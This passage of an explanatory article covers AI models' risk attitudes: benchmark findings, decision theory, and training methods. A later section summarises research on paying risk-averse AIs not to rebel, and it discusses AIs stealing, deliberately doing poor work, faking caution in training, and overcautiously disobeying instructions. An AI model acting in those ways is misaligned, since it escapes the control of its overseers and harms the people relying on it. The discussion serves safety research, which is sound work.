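| GPT-4o | Predicting lottery choices in Sydney | Far more cautious than the respondents |
| GPT-4o | Betting on red or blue boxes | Generally staked less than 50% |
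| o4-mini | Betting on red or blue boxes | Staked about 90% at all odds |
| GPT-4.1 | Half-chance of 20 tokens | Cautious: valued it at 7.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | Poker | Boldest of six models |
| GPT-5.6 | Half-chance of 20 tokens | Neutral: valued it at 9.49 |
| GPT-5.6 | Even chance of $5 million or $15 million | Mildly cautious: 8% risk premium |

Part of the disagreement comes from the models' age. An accurate finding about GPT-4o may still be a poor guide to GPT-5.6. Replacing a model with a newer version can therefore change how a system takes risks even if its owner changes nothing else.

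A model's measured risk attitude also depends on the task. When the odds are stated, the model can calculate the average payoff and choose by it. In poker, it must also judge its cards and its opponents. When it predicts a survey respondent's choice, its answer depends on what it believes about people. GPT-5.4 could therefore be bold at poker while a closely related model is neutral about a coin toss, and both results could be right.

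Wording has less effect on some newer models, but it still had a large effect on Claude Opus 5's choices and Opus 5.5's refusals. Wording can also determine what the model thinks it should maximise. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' stories, including one about crops, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told models to maximise a stated quantity. A model that changed its answer may just have been following that instruction.

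Reasoning before answering seems to move models towards expected value. Older GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they reasoned first. In the box game, Li and colleagues found that the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the strategy that maximises expected utility. In all four cities, o1-mini predicted less caution than GPT-4o, although in Dhaka the difference was too small to be reliable. Reasoning models differ from the others in more than reasoning, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which the same model answered with and without it.

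A company choosing a model should test the exact version it will deploy, with the same instructions, language and reasoning settings, on decisions like the ones it will make. It should repeat the test after every update. A score from someone else's test of coin-toss bets can help narrow down the candidates, but it can't show how a model will handle a 1% chance of a very large gain or loss.

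## Choosing the risk attitude a high-stakes decision calls for

A test can measure a system's risk attitude, but someone still has to decide what that attitude should be. A hospital and a research funder could use the same model and be right to want different behaviour from it. Four questions settle most of the matter, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. Who gains and who loses? People who bet their own money can reasonably choose how much risk to take. A self-driving car also endangers pedestrians, and its owner has no right to accept that danger for them.
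2. Can anyone undo a bad result? If so, a failure costs little and may teach something, which favours the option with the highest average. If not, the loss includes everything the person could have done afterwards, as it does for a gambler who goes broke.
3. Is the decision one of many independent ones? Luck mostly cancels out over thousands of separate decisions. It doesn't cancel out in a single decision, or when one cause affects them all.
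4. Does the law or a professional duty set a limit? A limit rules out some options before the system compares the rest, however good their averages are.

The third question can have two answers, because a choice a user faces once in a lifetime may be one of thousands for the company that built the system.

### One gamble for the user, ten thousand for the designer

Suppose a system chooses for 10,000 users, and can get each of them either a sure 40 or a 50% chance of 100. Two users can prefer different options without either making a mistake. One with CARA utility and a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 values the gamble at 38 and would take the 40, while one with log utility and a wealth of 100 values it at 41 and would gamble.

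The designer looks at the total. Taking the sure amount every time produces 400,000. If the outcomes are independent, gambling produces about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000, so gambling is practically certain to produce more than the sure amount. But about 5,000 users will get nothing, and many of them would have preferred the 40.

An artificial agent that cannot be morally responsible for its choices acts as a proxy for some person or group, and someone has to decide which. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. If the agent stands in for the user, it should take risks as the user would. If it stands in for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of such choices, Thoma argues that it should be risk-neutral in each one.

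Her main example is a rescue service that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first accident after careful thought, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100 independent emergencies, making that choice every time saves 100 people, while gambling every time saves 150 on average. The chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 is about 1 in 2,300, the same as the chance of losing money on Samuelson's 100 bets.

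The designer needs more repetitions when the gamble is only slightly better than the safe choice. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 emergencies, that gamble has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe choice. It would take roughly 27,000 emergencies, more than any rescue service has, to bring this down to 1%.

Thoma gives reasons for taking each side. Users should perhaps decide because reasonable people disagree about risk, and because users may have to answer for what the system does and will feel responsible for it. But the designer's decision settles thousands of cases, and a designer who copies the users' caution knows that more people will almost certainly die as a result. Sharing the responsibility doesn't remove the conflict. It seems unfair to blame a user for a gamble that made sense only as one of thousands,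 or to blame a designer for deaths that resulted from respecting users' wishes.

People can often share the payoff from a gamble when it is money, though not when it is lives. Thoma's examples do not allow sharing, but if the 10,000 users agree to pool their winnings, each gets 50, give or take about 0.5, and everyone is better off than with the sure 40. A designer should therefore find out whether users can pool the risk before imposing it on them.

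### When the gambles fail together

Both the designer's confidence and the pooling arrangement depend on the gambles being independent. Suppose the gambles all rely on the same unchecked forecast. If it is sound, every user has a 70% chance of winning, and if not, 30%. The two cases are equally likely, so each user still has a 50% chance of winning 100.

The total will now be about 700,000 or about 300,000. Gambling has a 50% chance of doing worse than the sure 400,000, and adding more users doesn't reduce that chance. If a single event decides every gamble, the total is either 1,000,000 or nothing.

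The average is still 500,000, so a risk-neutral designer would still gamble. But Thoma argued for risk neutrality because it almost certainly leads to a better total, and in this case it no longer does. The designer now has to choose a risk attitude too. This case may be common among AI systems, because copies of one model share its errors.

### Buchak's case for caution

A concave utility curve can explain why a user refuses the gamble for money, but it explains the rescue example poorly, because it would mean that the third life saved is worth less than the first. An expected-utility maximiser who values every life equally has to send the team to the second accident.

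The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits the safer choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. If a gamble gives a utility of H with probability *p* and a lower utility of L otherwise, its value is

L + *r*(*p*)(H − L)

The decision-maker is sure of getting at least L, and *r*(*p*) is the weight they give to the chance of getting more. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of 100 is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, and a 50% chance of saving three people is worth 0.75 lives, less than saving one for certain. Since *p*² is the chance of succeeding twice in a row, the decision-maker in effect imagines playing each gamble twice and counts only the worse result.

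With more than two outcomes, each step up in utility is weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of gaining at least that much. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes someone deciding whether to leave a dull job, with a utility of 4, for a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser leaves. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² counts the guaranteed 1 in full, gives the 80% chance of at least 3 more a weight of 0.64, and gives the 30% chance of at least another 2 a weight of 0.09. The last unit has almost no weight. The total is 3.10, so they stay. Someone with *r*(*p*) = √*p* gives more weight to the better outcomes, values the start-up at 4.88 and leaves.

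Buchak argues that all these people are rational, because knowing how good and how likely each outcome is does not tell us how to combine the outcomes into one value. A person must also decide how much to give up in the best cases to improve the worst ones. Weighting each outcome by its probability is one way to do this, and she sees no reason to treat it as special. She does require that *r* run from 0 to 1 and never fall as the probability rises. She also thinks some risk attitudes are coherent but unreasonable.

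The theory can fit Allais's choices, which no utility curve alone can. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.2 and utility equal to money, the sure $2,400 beats the first gamble, which is worth $2,398. In the second pair, the 33% chance of $2,500, worth $661, beats the 34% chance of $2,400, worth $658. The fit depends on the function, because someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would choose the $2,400 option both times. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that the theory struggles with these choices when we describe the outcomes in full. A full description has to include uncertainty about how a $2,400 prize would affect someone's life.

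Squaring the probability also sharply reduces the value of long shots. The 1% chance of 5,000 from the second section is worth only 0.5 under this rule, even though it carries no risk of loss.

### What expected-utility theorists object to

In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) explains how such a person can pay to avoid information. Suppose a bag holds 89 white balls, 10 red and 1 black. The safe option yields 100 units of utility whatever the colour. The bold option yields 100 on white, 200 on red and nothing on black. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the bold option is worth 99.01, so the person prefers the safe one.

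Now suppose someone offers to say whether the ball is white before she chooses. If it is white, both options pay 100. If it isn't, the bold option has a 10 in 11 chance of paying 200, which is worth 165 to her, so she will take it. She can foresee this, and she now considers the bold option worse, so she would pay up to 0.99 not to hear the answer. An expected-utility maximiser values the bold option at 109 from the start and has no reason to avoid the information.

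Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the person can either settle on a plan and stick to it, or treat her later self as a different person whose choices she can't control. If she sticks to a plan, she hears the answer and takes the safe option anyway. If she treats her later self as a different person, refusing the information is the best she can do, because no single decision open to her now would secure the better plan. Briggs answers that the better plan is available, since the person could carry out every step of it. Buchak accepts that anyone who agrees with Briggs about this, and also thinks people should choose by predicting what their later selves will do, must reject her own theory.

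The objection is less serious for a machine, because designing a system to commit to a plan and follow it is easier than getting a person to do so.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that risk-weighted values are bad estimates of what options will pay. Consider a bet that pays 100 on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails, and a sure 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three at 50, while someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² values them at 25, 25 and 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors total 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that the values are meant to rank options, not to predict their payoffs, but she concedes that her theory gives up valuing an option by estimating its payoff accurately. An engineer who uses the theory should therefore record the expected payoff separately, so that others can tell whether a value of 25 reflects caution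 or a poor forecast.

Pettigrew also suggests that expected-utility theory can describe such a person if we let the utility of an outcome depend on the gamble it belongs to. In Buchak's example, a gamble's outcomes originally have utilities of 3, 5 and 6. Their new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Moving the zero point of the original scale changes the new order, even though the person's choices stay the same.

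Briggs's other objection is that the theory makes it hard to value the parts of a decision separately. A 50% chance of 100 is worth 25, but two independent chances like this are worth 62.5 together. If a company has one program value each bet and another add up the values, it will get 50, which is too low.

This also explains part of the conflict between the user and the designer. The table shows the value of all 10,000 gambles taken together, using *r*(*p*) = *p*² and treating the total payoff as utility. The alternative to the gambles is a sure 400,000.

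| How the 10,000 gambles are linked | Average total | Chance of less than 400,000 | Value with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 500,000 | Practically zero | 497,000 |
| 70% chance for everyone or 30% for everyone | 500,000 | 50% | 399,000 |
| One coin toss decides them all | 500,000 | 50% | 250,000 |

A user with this risk attitude refuses the gamble, but an equally cautious designer accepts it for everyone if the outcomes are independent. They disagree because the user is considering one gamble and the designer is considering many. When the gambles fail together, the designer refuses too.

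### Matching users, offering profiles or setting limits

If several risk attitudes are rational, a developer has to decide whose attitude to build into the system. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from full control by the user to one fixed attitude for everyone. These reduce to three approaches, which a developer can combine.

The system can match each user's attitude to risk. This suits an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, such as by booking their travel or negotiating for them. It also respects people who care about risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and wins. If she cares only about the money, she has lost nothing. If she didn't want anyone taking such risks with her savings, the adviser has deprived her of something despite the profit.

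Matching a system's risk attitude to its user's requires evidence of how the user takes risks in the kind of decision the system will make. Such evidence is hard to get, because Clatterbuck and colleagues find that measurements vary with the person, the method and the context, and that choices about imaginary money don't predict real ones. A language model's guess can't replace this evidence, given how far GPT-4o overestimated people's caution. Even a perfect measurement may not show which attitude the system should have. Someone who dislikes both short-term losses and a poor retirement can't avoid both, because the safest investments tend to grow slowly. A user may also have an attitude that no system should copy, such as a willingness to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

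An exact match in risk attitude matters less when the system knows much more than the user. Suppose half of all gambles have a 90% chance of paying 100, the other half have a 10% chance, and only the system can tell which is which. The CARA user above sees a 50% chance every time and takes the guaranteed 40. A risk-neutral system takes the good gambles and chooses the 40 over the bad ones, for an average of 65. The user would make the same choices with the same information. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes a similar point about matching values.

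That 2025 paper proves that a person should hand over all their decisions to a system only if its values almost exactly match their own. Handing over one kind of decision can still be rational when the match is worse, if the system is accurate enough.

The developer can offer a few risk profiles instead of matching each user's own risk attitude. Investment firms do this with cautious, moderate and aggressive portfolios. This approach requires a track record for each profile, including its worst results, and evidence that users understand what they are choosing. The profiles will fit some people badly, and users can choose only from those the developer offers.

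The developer also needs a default for people who don't choose. Thoma is attracted to Buchak's principle of using the most cautious attitude a reasonable person might have. Buchak uses the principle to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that her method can recommend choices that every rational person affected would reject. In a 2026 talk, Buchak sets out a wider framework for taking risks on others' behalf, whether or not we know their attitudes.

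Finally, the developer can set limits that apply to everyone. The developer then needs evidence about what harm a limit prevents, who would have suffered it, and what good options the limit removes. The case for a limit is strongest when it prevents harm to people who never agreed to the risk. When only the user can lose, a limit is paternalistic, and it may reflect the developer's fear of lawsuits or bad publicity more than the user's interests.

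### Emergency triage

In emergency triage, caution with one patient can delay care for another, because a hospital makes thousands of these decisions and a doctor can examine only one patient at a time. This weakens the case for as much caution as possible, which otherwise seems strong because patients bear the result, rarely choose the system, and may die because of a mistake.

In the earlier medical example, a missed illness counted as a loss of 50 and a needless referral as a loss of 1, so referral was better above a 2% chance of illness. A hospital that applied *r*(*p*) = *p*² to each patient would refer above about 1%. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 1.5% chance. Sending them all home would miss about 15 illnesses, a loss of 750, while referring them all would produce about 985 needless referrals, a loss of 985. The extra caution would therefore do more harm than good by the hospital's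 own figures.

If the doctors still want to refer these patients, they probably think a missed illness is worse than 50 needless referrals, and they should raise that number. At 100, the referral threshold falls to about 1% without any risk aversion, and everyone can see the reason for it.

Making a decision reversible can also change the threshold. If a phone call the next day would catch four out of five missed illnesses in time, the average loss from a miss falls from 50 to 10. The threshold then rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%, if the call itself adds almost nothing to the loss.

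Extra caution is more useful against errors that affect many patients at once. If a new infection raises the true chance of illness from 1.5% to 6%, sending the 1,000 patients home misses 60 illnesses instead of 15. The hospital can guard against this by having doctors examine a random sample of the patients the system would send home. It can also require a doctor to see anyone with certain symptoms, whatever the system's estimate. Language models differ in how cautiously they respond to danger, so the hospital should also test its own model.

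### A pension fund

A market crash hits all of a pension fund's members together, however many there are. Their position is close to one in which a single coin toss decides every member's gamble, so the fund's size gives its manager no reason to be risk-neutral on their behalf. Each member has only one retirement, and trustees' legal duties limit what the fund can do.

Suppose an investment plan gives a member an even chance of a yearly pension of 30,000 or 60,000. With constant relative risk aversion of 2 and no other income, she would accept a sure 40,000 instead, although the average is 45,000. If she also has a secure income of 15,000, she would want at least 41,250. The right amount of risk therefore depends on her other income, which the fund may not know.

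Offering profiles works fairly well here. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that shows how three portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value of $10,000 | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

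Someone about to retire with $500,000 would lose $222,000 in the aggressive portfolio's worst fall and $70,000 in the conservative one's. A 30-year-old has decades to recover and will keep paying in. Giving everyone the most cautious profile by default would protect the older member, but over a period like this one it would leave the younger member with less than half as much as the aggressive portfolio would. The fund should at least vary the default with age. The table covers only one period, though, and the next 45 years may be worse for stocks.

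A fund that uses a language model should specify which risk profile the model follows. Without that instruction, some models are unusually cautious about pensions, as the previous section described. That caution may suit some members, but the choice shouldn't be left to the model.

### A portfolio of research projects

Most failed research projects lose only time and money, and a funder can stop a bad one early. A large funder also supports many projects, and much of the benefit from a success goes to other people. These conditions favour long shots, so too much caution is usually a worse error than too little.

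Suppose a funder can support 100 independent projects that cost 1 each. A safe project has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 1.5, for an average of 1.35. A long shot has a 5% chance of producing 60, for an average of 3. A hundred safe projects produce about 135 in total. A hundred long shots produce 300 on average, but they have about a 12% chance of doing worse than the safe projects and a 0.6% chance of producing nothing.

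A funder with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who judges each proposal separately values a long shot at 0.15, well below its cost, and rejects all of them. If the same funder values each set of 100 as a whole, the long shots are worth about 227 and the safe projects about 132. Judging the whole portfolio therefore leads the funder to choose the long shots without becoming any bolder. An AI reviewer that ranks proposals by their chance of success will make the cautious mistake of favouring safe projects, whatever the funder's attitude to risk.

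The case for long shots depends on the 5% estimate being right. If the true chance is below 2.25%, the safe projects do better on average. The optimiser's curse makes such overestimates likely among the proposals that look best. The funder should compare past predictions with results, and avoid choosing 100 projects that all depend on the same unproven idea.

A small company that can afford only five long shots has a 77% chance of seeing them all fail. The company may be right to refuse them unless it can share the costs and rewards with others. Even a funder with 100 projects needs a separate limit for dangerous work, such as an experiment that could release a pathogen, because outsiders would bear the harm and successes in the other 99 projects would not undo it.

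## Building the chosen risk attitude into the system

A developer who has chosen a risk attitude can build it into a system in several ways.

| Method | What the developer changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calculation | A program applies the chosen formula to the model's estimates | Needs payoffs and probabilities as numbers |
| Instructions | The prompt describes the attitude | Stops working if the prompt is missing |
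| Examples | The prompt shows sample choices | Unstable effects |
| New reward | Training scores outcomes differently | Affects only the outcomes that it scores |
| Training on gambles | The model learns from correct choices | May not carry over to larger stakes |
| Training a character | The model learns to behave like a described agent | Works much better on some models than others |
| Outside limits | The system needs approval for some actions | Leaves the model's attitude unchanged |

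The separate calculation is the easiest to check. In the triage example, the model would supply only each patient's probability of illness, and an ordinary program would apply the referral threshold. But an AI agent that negotiates contracts or writes software makes hundreds of small choices whose payoffs and odds nobody has listed, so the model itself needs to have the chosen risk attitude.

### Telling a model how much risk to take

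*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares instructions, examples in the prompt and post-training as ways to change a language model's risk attitude. Instructions could make a model more or less cautious but did not set a precise degree of caution, and examples seemed to have unstable effects. Post-training was more effective.

The degree of risk aversion matters because very different agents can all satisfy the instruction "be risk-averse". With constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility, an agent with a coefficient of 0.001 values a 50% chance of winning 100 at about 49, while one with a coefficient of 0.1 values it at about 7.

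An instruction can specify how risk-averse a model should be. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a written description of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and a coefficient of 0.01. The description included the utility formula and an instruction to work out each option's expected utility before choosing. On a set of imaginary gambles, the models then chose the option with the highest expected utility under that formula about 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 10% to 44% without the description.

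A precise instruction is therefore worth trying first if the developer controls every prompt. It takes little effort to write and a minute to change. But it stops working when a user overrides it or a program leaves it out, and it may not undo an attitude that comes from earlier training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that the caution from alignment training persisted despite prompts.

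### Changing the reward

The designer of a system that learns from rewards can replace the payoff with its utility. A trading system might receive a reward of 1 − exp(−0.01 × profit) instead of the profit. The designer has to apply the formula to the total profit, because applying it to each trade ignores the chance that the trades fail together.

Suppose each of 100 trades is equally likely to win 2 or lose 1. With a coefficient of 0.01, one trade is worth about 0.49, so a system that scores trades separately accepts them all. If all 100 depend on the same event, the system is taking an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. The formula values that gamble at −36, so a system that scores the total refuses it.

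Developers of language models can change the reward too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences to score answers, and training raises the average score. This average can be high even when a few answers are disastrous. If 99 answers score 10 and one scores −500, the average is 4.9, which is higher than the average of 100 answers that all score 4. CVaR, the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, reverses the ranking. Over the worst 5%, the first set averages −92 and the second averages 4.

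*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on CVaR instead of the average. On the prompts most likely to lead to bad answers, its model earned a higher average reward than the alternatives, including ordinary training from human feedback. However, the developer has to choose what fraction of the worst outcomes CVaR covers before training, and has to train another model to change it.

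### One model with an adjustable setting

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes the worst fraction as an input, so an operator can change it later. In each round of training, the method draws prompts and a fraction for each one. The model writes several answers at that setting, and a reward model scores them. A second, small network estimates the score that separates the worst answers from the rest. Training then adjusts both networks to raise

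*t* − (1/*f*) E[max(*t* − X, 0)]

X is an answer's score, *f* is the fraction and *t* is the threshold. The score includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. At the best threshold, the formula equals CVaR. For the earlier option with a 90% chance of paying 10, a fraction of 20% and a threshold of 10 give 10 − 1/0.2 = 5, the same CVaR as before.

A small additional network applies the setting by blending five small sets of changes to the model's parameters according to the fraction. In the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, this increased the number of parameters by about 1% and the training time by 8%.

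Liu and colleagues trained the model on fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it on those in between. The table gives some of its harmlessness scores, where higher is better.

| Model | Average over worst 20% | Average over worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| No further training, risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
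| Trained only on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate model for each fraction | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model performed nearly as well as separate models. But a developer who wanted only harmless answers could have used just the model trained on the worst 10%, which did almost as well at both settings. Adjustability seemed more useful for writing positive film reviews. Over the worst 80% of reviews, the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.79, although the scores varied by 0.2 or more between training runs.

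Instructions worked poorly here, unlike in Dhoot and colleagues' tests. The model was more than 100 times smaller than the smallest one they tested, and it had no formula for working out the right answer.

The scores came mostly from the same kind of automated scorer that guided the training, so the model may have learned to get high scores without giving better answers. Results were broadly similar when a separate language model judged the answers, but no people judged them. Liu and colleagues also leave open how an operator should choose the fraction.

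This training makes a model cautious about the quality of its answers, which is different from making it cautious with money. An AI financial adviser trained this way could write fewer offensive replies and still recommend a reckless investment, unless the reward model also penalises bad investment advice.

### Making an AI cautious about its own resources

The methods so far concern risks a system takes on other people's behalf. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers risks an AI might take on its own behalf. It recommends training AIs to have CARA utility for resources under their own control, such as money and computing power. This is meant to limit the danger if an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

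Suppose a misaligned AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it the whole universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. People could offer to pay it for cooperating and let it spend the money as it likes, within limits. But if the AI is risk-neutral, it will refuse any certain payment worth less than half the universe. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, they would have to promise it 98% of the universe.

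An AI with CARA utility and a coefficient of 0.01 would settle for about $394. Its utility can never rise above 1, so a 50% chance of unlimited resources is worth at most 0.5. A 51% chance of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−3.94)), which is slightly more. In general, if *p* is the chance of payment, *q* is the chance that a rebellion succeeds and *a* is the coefficient, the smallest sufficient payment is

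(1/*a*) ln(*p* / (*p* − *q*))

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed, *a* = 0.01 | Payment needed, *a* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $82 | $0.82 million |
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.60 million |
| 98% | 99% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

The AI in the last column is almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums. It values a 50% chance of $2,001 at about $1,000, yet $3.94 million is enough to outweigh a 50% chance of everything. The proposal can therefore work over a wide range of coefficients, which helps because training is imprecise. These amounts are the present value of all future pay. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 equals about 10 cents a day and $3.94 million about $1,000 a day. Forethought suggests paying more than the minimum, to allow for errors and because AIs may deserve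 fair pay.

These deals are cheap because the AI's utility has a ceiling. Under logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the payment needed rises with the amount the AI could win by rebelling. An AI with log utility that would own $100 after a failed rebellion would want $10¹⁶ for certain to give up a 50% chance of $10³⁰.

CARA has two further advantages. Because wealth does not affect a CARA agent's choices, trainers can tell whether the AI chose correctly without knowing what it already owns. And, like the CARA version of Samuelson's colleague, an AI with many copies couldn't justify a gamble on the grounds that the risks average out.

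Forethought accepts that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of getting the universe seems unwise. But it sees no reason why an AI would abandon this preference, since it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and nobody can exploit it by leading the AI through a cycle of trades that loses money.

### An AI that expects to win, and one that steals

The last row of the table shows the main gap in the proposal. An AI that thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid will rebel, whatever the offer. Forethought replies that less powerful AIs will probably come first, and that these may include the same AI at an earlier stage of training. Such an AI has reason to suspect that an apparent opportunity to rebel is a test or that someone is watching. People could pay it to reveal its goals or to do safety research, which might help them align the more powerful AIs that follow.

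This reply limits the proposal to a period before AIs become very powerful. The proposal depends on AIs' trust as well as their caution. If an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of winning if it rebels and only a 40% chance of being paid if it cooperates, it will rebel even if it is extremely risk-averse. Forethought therefore recommends paying AIs during training and use, making public commitments and building a long record of kept promises, which is easier when the payments are small.

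Too much caution causes the opposite problem. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 cooperates, but one with a coefficient above about 0.07 steals, because it gives more weight to the near-certainty than to the larger sum. Forethought proposes avoiding such high coefficients.

A moderate coefficient doesn't stop the AI from stealing if it can steal enough. With a coefficient of 0.01 and a 51% chance of being paid, it would steal $73 at the same 99% odds however high its wage. Making the AI more confident of being paid works better than raising its wage. If it were 99.9% sure of receiving its $394, it would refuse any theft at those odds worth less than about $455. A lower coefficient also helps. With a coefficient of 0.000001 and only a 51% chance of being paid, the AI would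 refuse to steal less than about $700,000, but its wage would be $3.94 million, 10,000 times as much.

### Whether a cautious AI would still be useful

Forethought argues that a cautious AI could still be useful to a research funder who wants to support long shots, because the AI needs to be cautious only about its own pay, and its employer can design that pay to produce a different attitude to other people's money. Hedge funds use bonuses in a similar way, to get traders who are cautious about their own wealth to take risks with the fund's.

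For the AI with a coefficient of 0.01, such a scheme could pay nothing if the client makes no profit, $28.77 for a profit of 500 and $69.31 for a profit of 1,000. The AI's utilities from these payments are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so they rise in a straight line with the client's profit. The AI therefore values a 50% chance of a 1,000 profit for the client the same as a certain profit of 500, which makes it risk-neutral with the client's money.

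Forethought also argues that diminishing utility need not make the AI work less hard as it gets richer. Utility describes its choices between gambles, not how hard it will work for another dollar. Payment might also discourage a misaligned AI from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose finishing a task would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. The risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe in return, and the CARA one would require $1.99.

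All this requires someone to measure the result. For work that is hard to judge, such as safety research, Forethought suggests promising to pay later, once people can evaluate it. With a five-year delay and a 10% discount rate, the $394 becomes about $633.

A more serious worry is that an AI that is extremely risk-averse about human welfare may disobey any instruction that slightly raises the chance of catastrophe, even if people consider the risk worth taking. Forethought says that payment would often help but wouldn't solve the problem, and advises against combining CARA with an unlimited goal of maximising welfare. It prefers AIs that follow instructions within set rules.

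### From small gambles to astronomical ones

The proposal also depends on caution about small gambles carrying over to enormous ones, because nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world. Forethought acknowledges that the training may not carry over, and that an AI which already wants vast resources could fake caution in training and rebel later. It argues that the approach is still worth trying because risk aversion has a simple formula, trainers can score it accurately, and almost any strong preference for modest, reliable pay would give some protection.

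In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes gambles, then tested it on imaginary gambles with astronomical prizes. The safe option, "Cooperate", offered a better chance of a smaller prize. It had the higher expected utility under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a coefficient of 0.01, while the risky option had the higher expected value.

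Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. The results afterwards depended on the method:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate worked answers that followed the CARA formula, and raised the rate to about 70%.
- Tie training replaced some of those questions with ones in which two or more options were exactly tied for best. It also reached about 70%.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of answers and taught the model to favour the CARA answer over the one with the higher expected value. It reached 52%.
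- Activation steering left the model's parameters unchanged and added a pattern to its internal activity while it answered. It reached 39%.

The conference abstract of the same paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, reports 65% for supervised fine-tuning, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO, with mixed results for activation steering. Small differences between the methods therefore mean little. Both versions report similar effects in other models, and the conference abstract reports no significant loss on a general-knowledge test.

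The change from 2% to 70% is large, especially as the stakes spanned 98 orders of magnitude. But a model that picks the safe option 70% of the time is far from safe. Over ten independent choices, it would pick the safe option every time in only about 3% of cases. Zhang and colleagues agree that the effect is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

They also trained a reward model, which ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. So the reward model learned to recognise the right degree of caution much more reliably than the trained models applied it. A developer could use such a reward model to guide further training or check another model's decisions.

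### Training a character

A model trained on menus of gambles may learn how to answer the menus without becoming risk-averse in general. Dhoot and colleagues tried to avoid this by training models to adopt a character, described in a "constitution" that listed traits such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and gave the CARA formula with a coefficient of 0.01. They wrote 12 versions of the constitution and trained a separate copy of each of four models on every version.

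The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. None of them presented a menu of gambles with numerical odds. The model answered without seeing the constitution. A second copy, with the constitution in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would have been to write each word of the answer. Training moved the first copy's probabilities towards the second's, so that it answered more as if it had the constitution too.

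For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues trained other copies with Zhang and colleagues' supervised, tie-training and DPO methods. The table shows how often each model chose the CARA option, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | Average of 12 characters | Best character | Best of Zhang's methods | Best character's constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
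| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 49% | 54% | 69% (supervised) | 85% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 77% | 86% | 66% (supervised) | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 32% | 39% | 43% (DPO) | 86% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 69% | 91% | 89% (tie training) | 88% |

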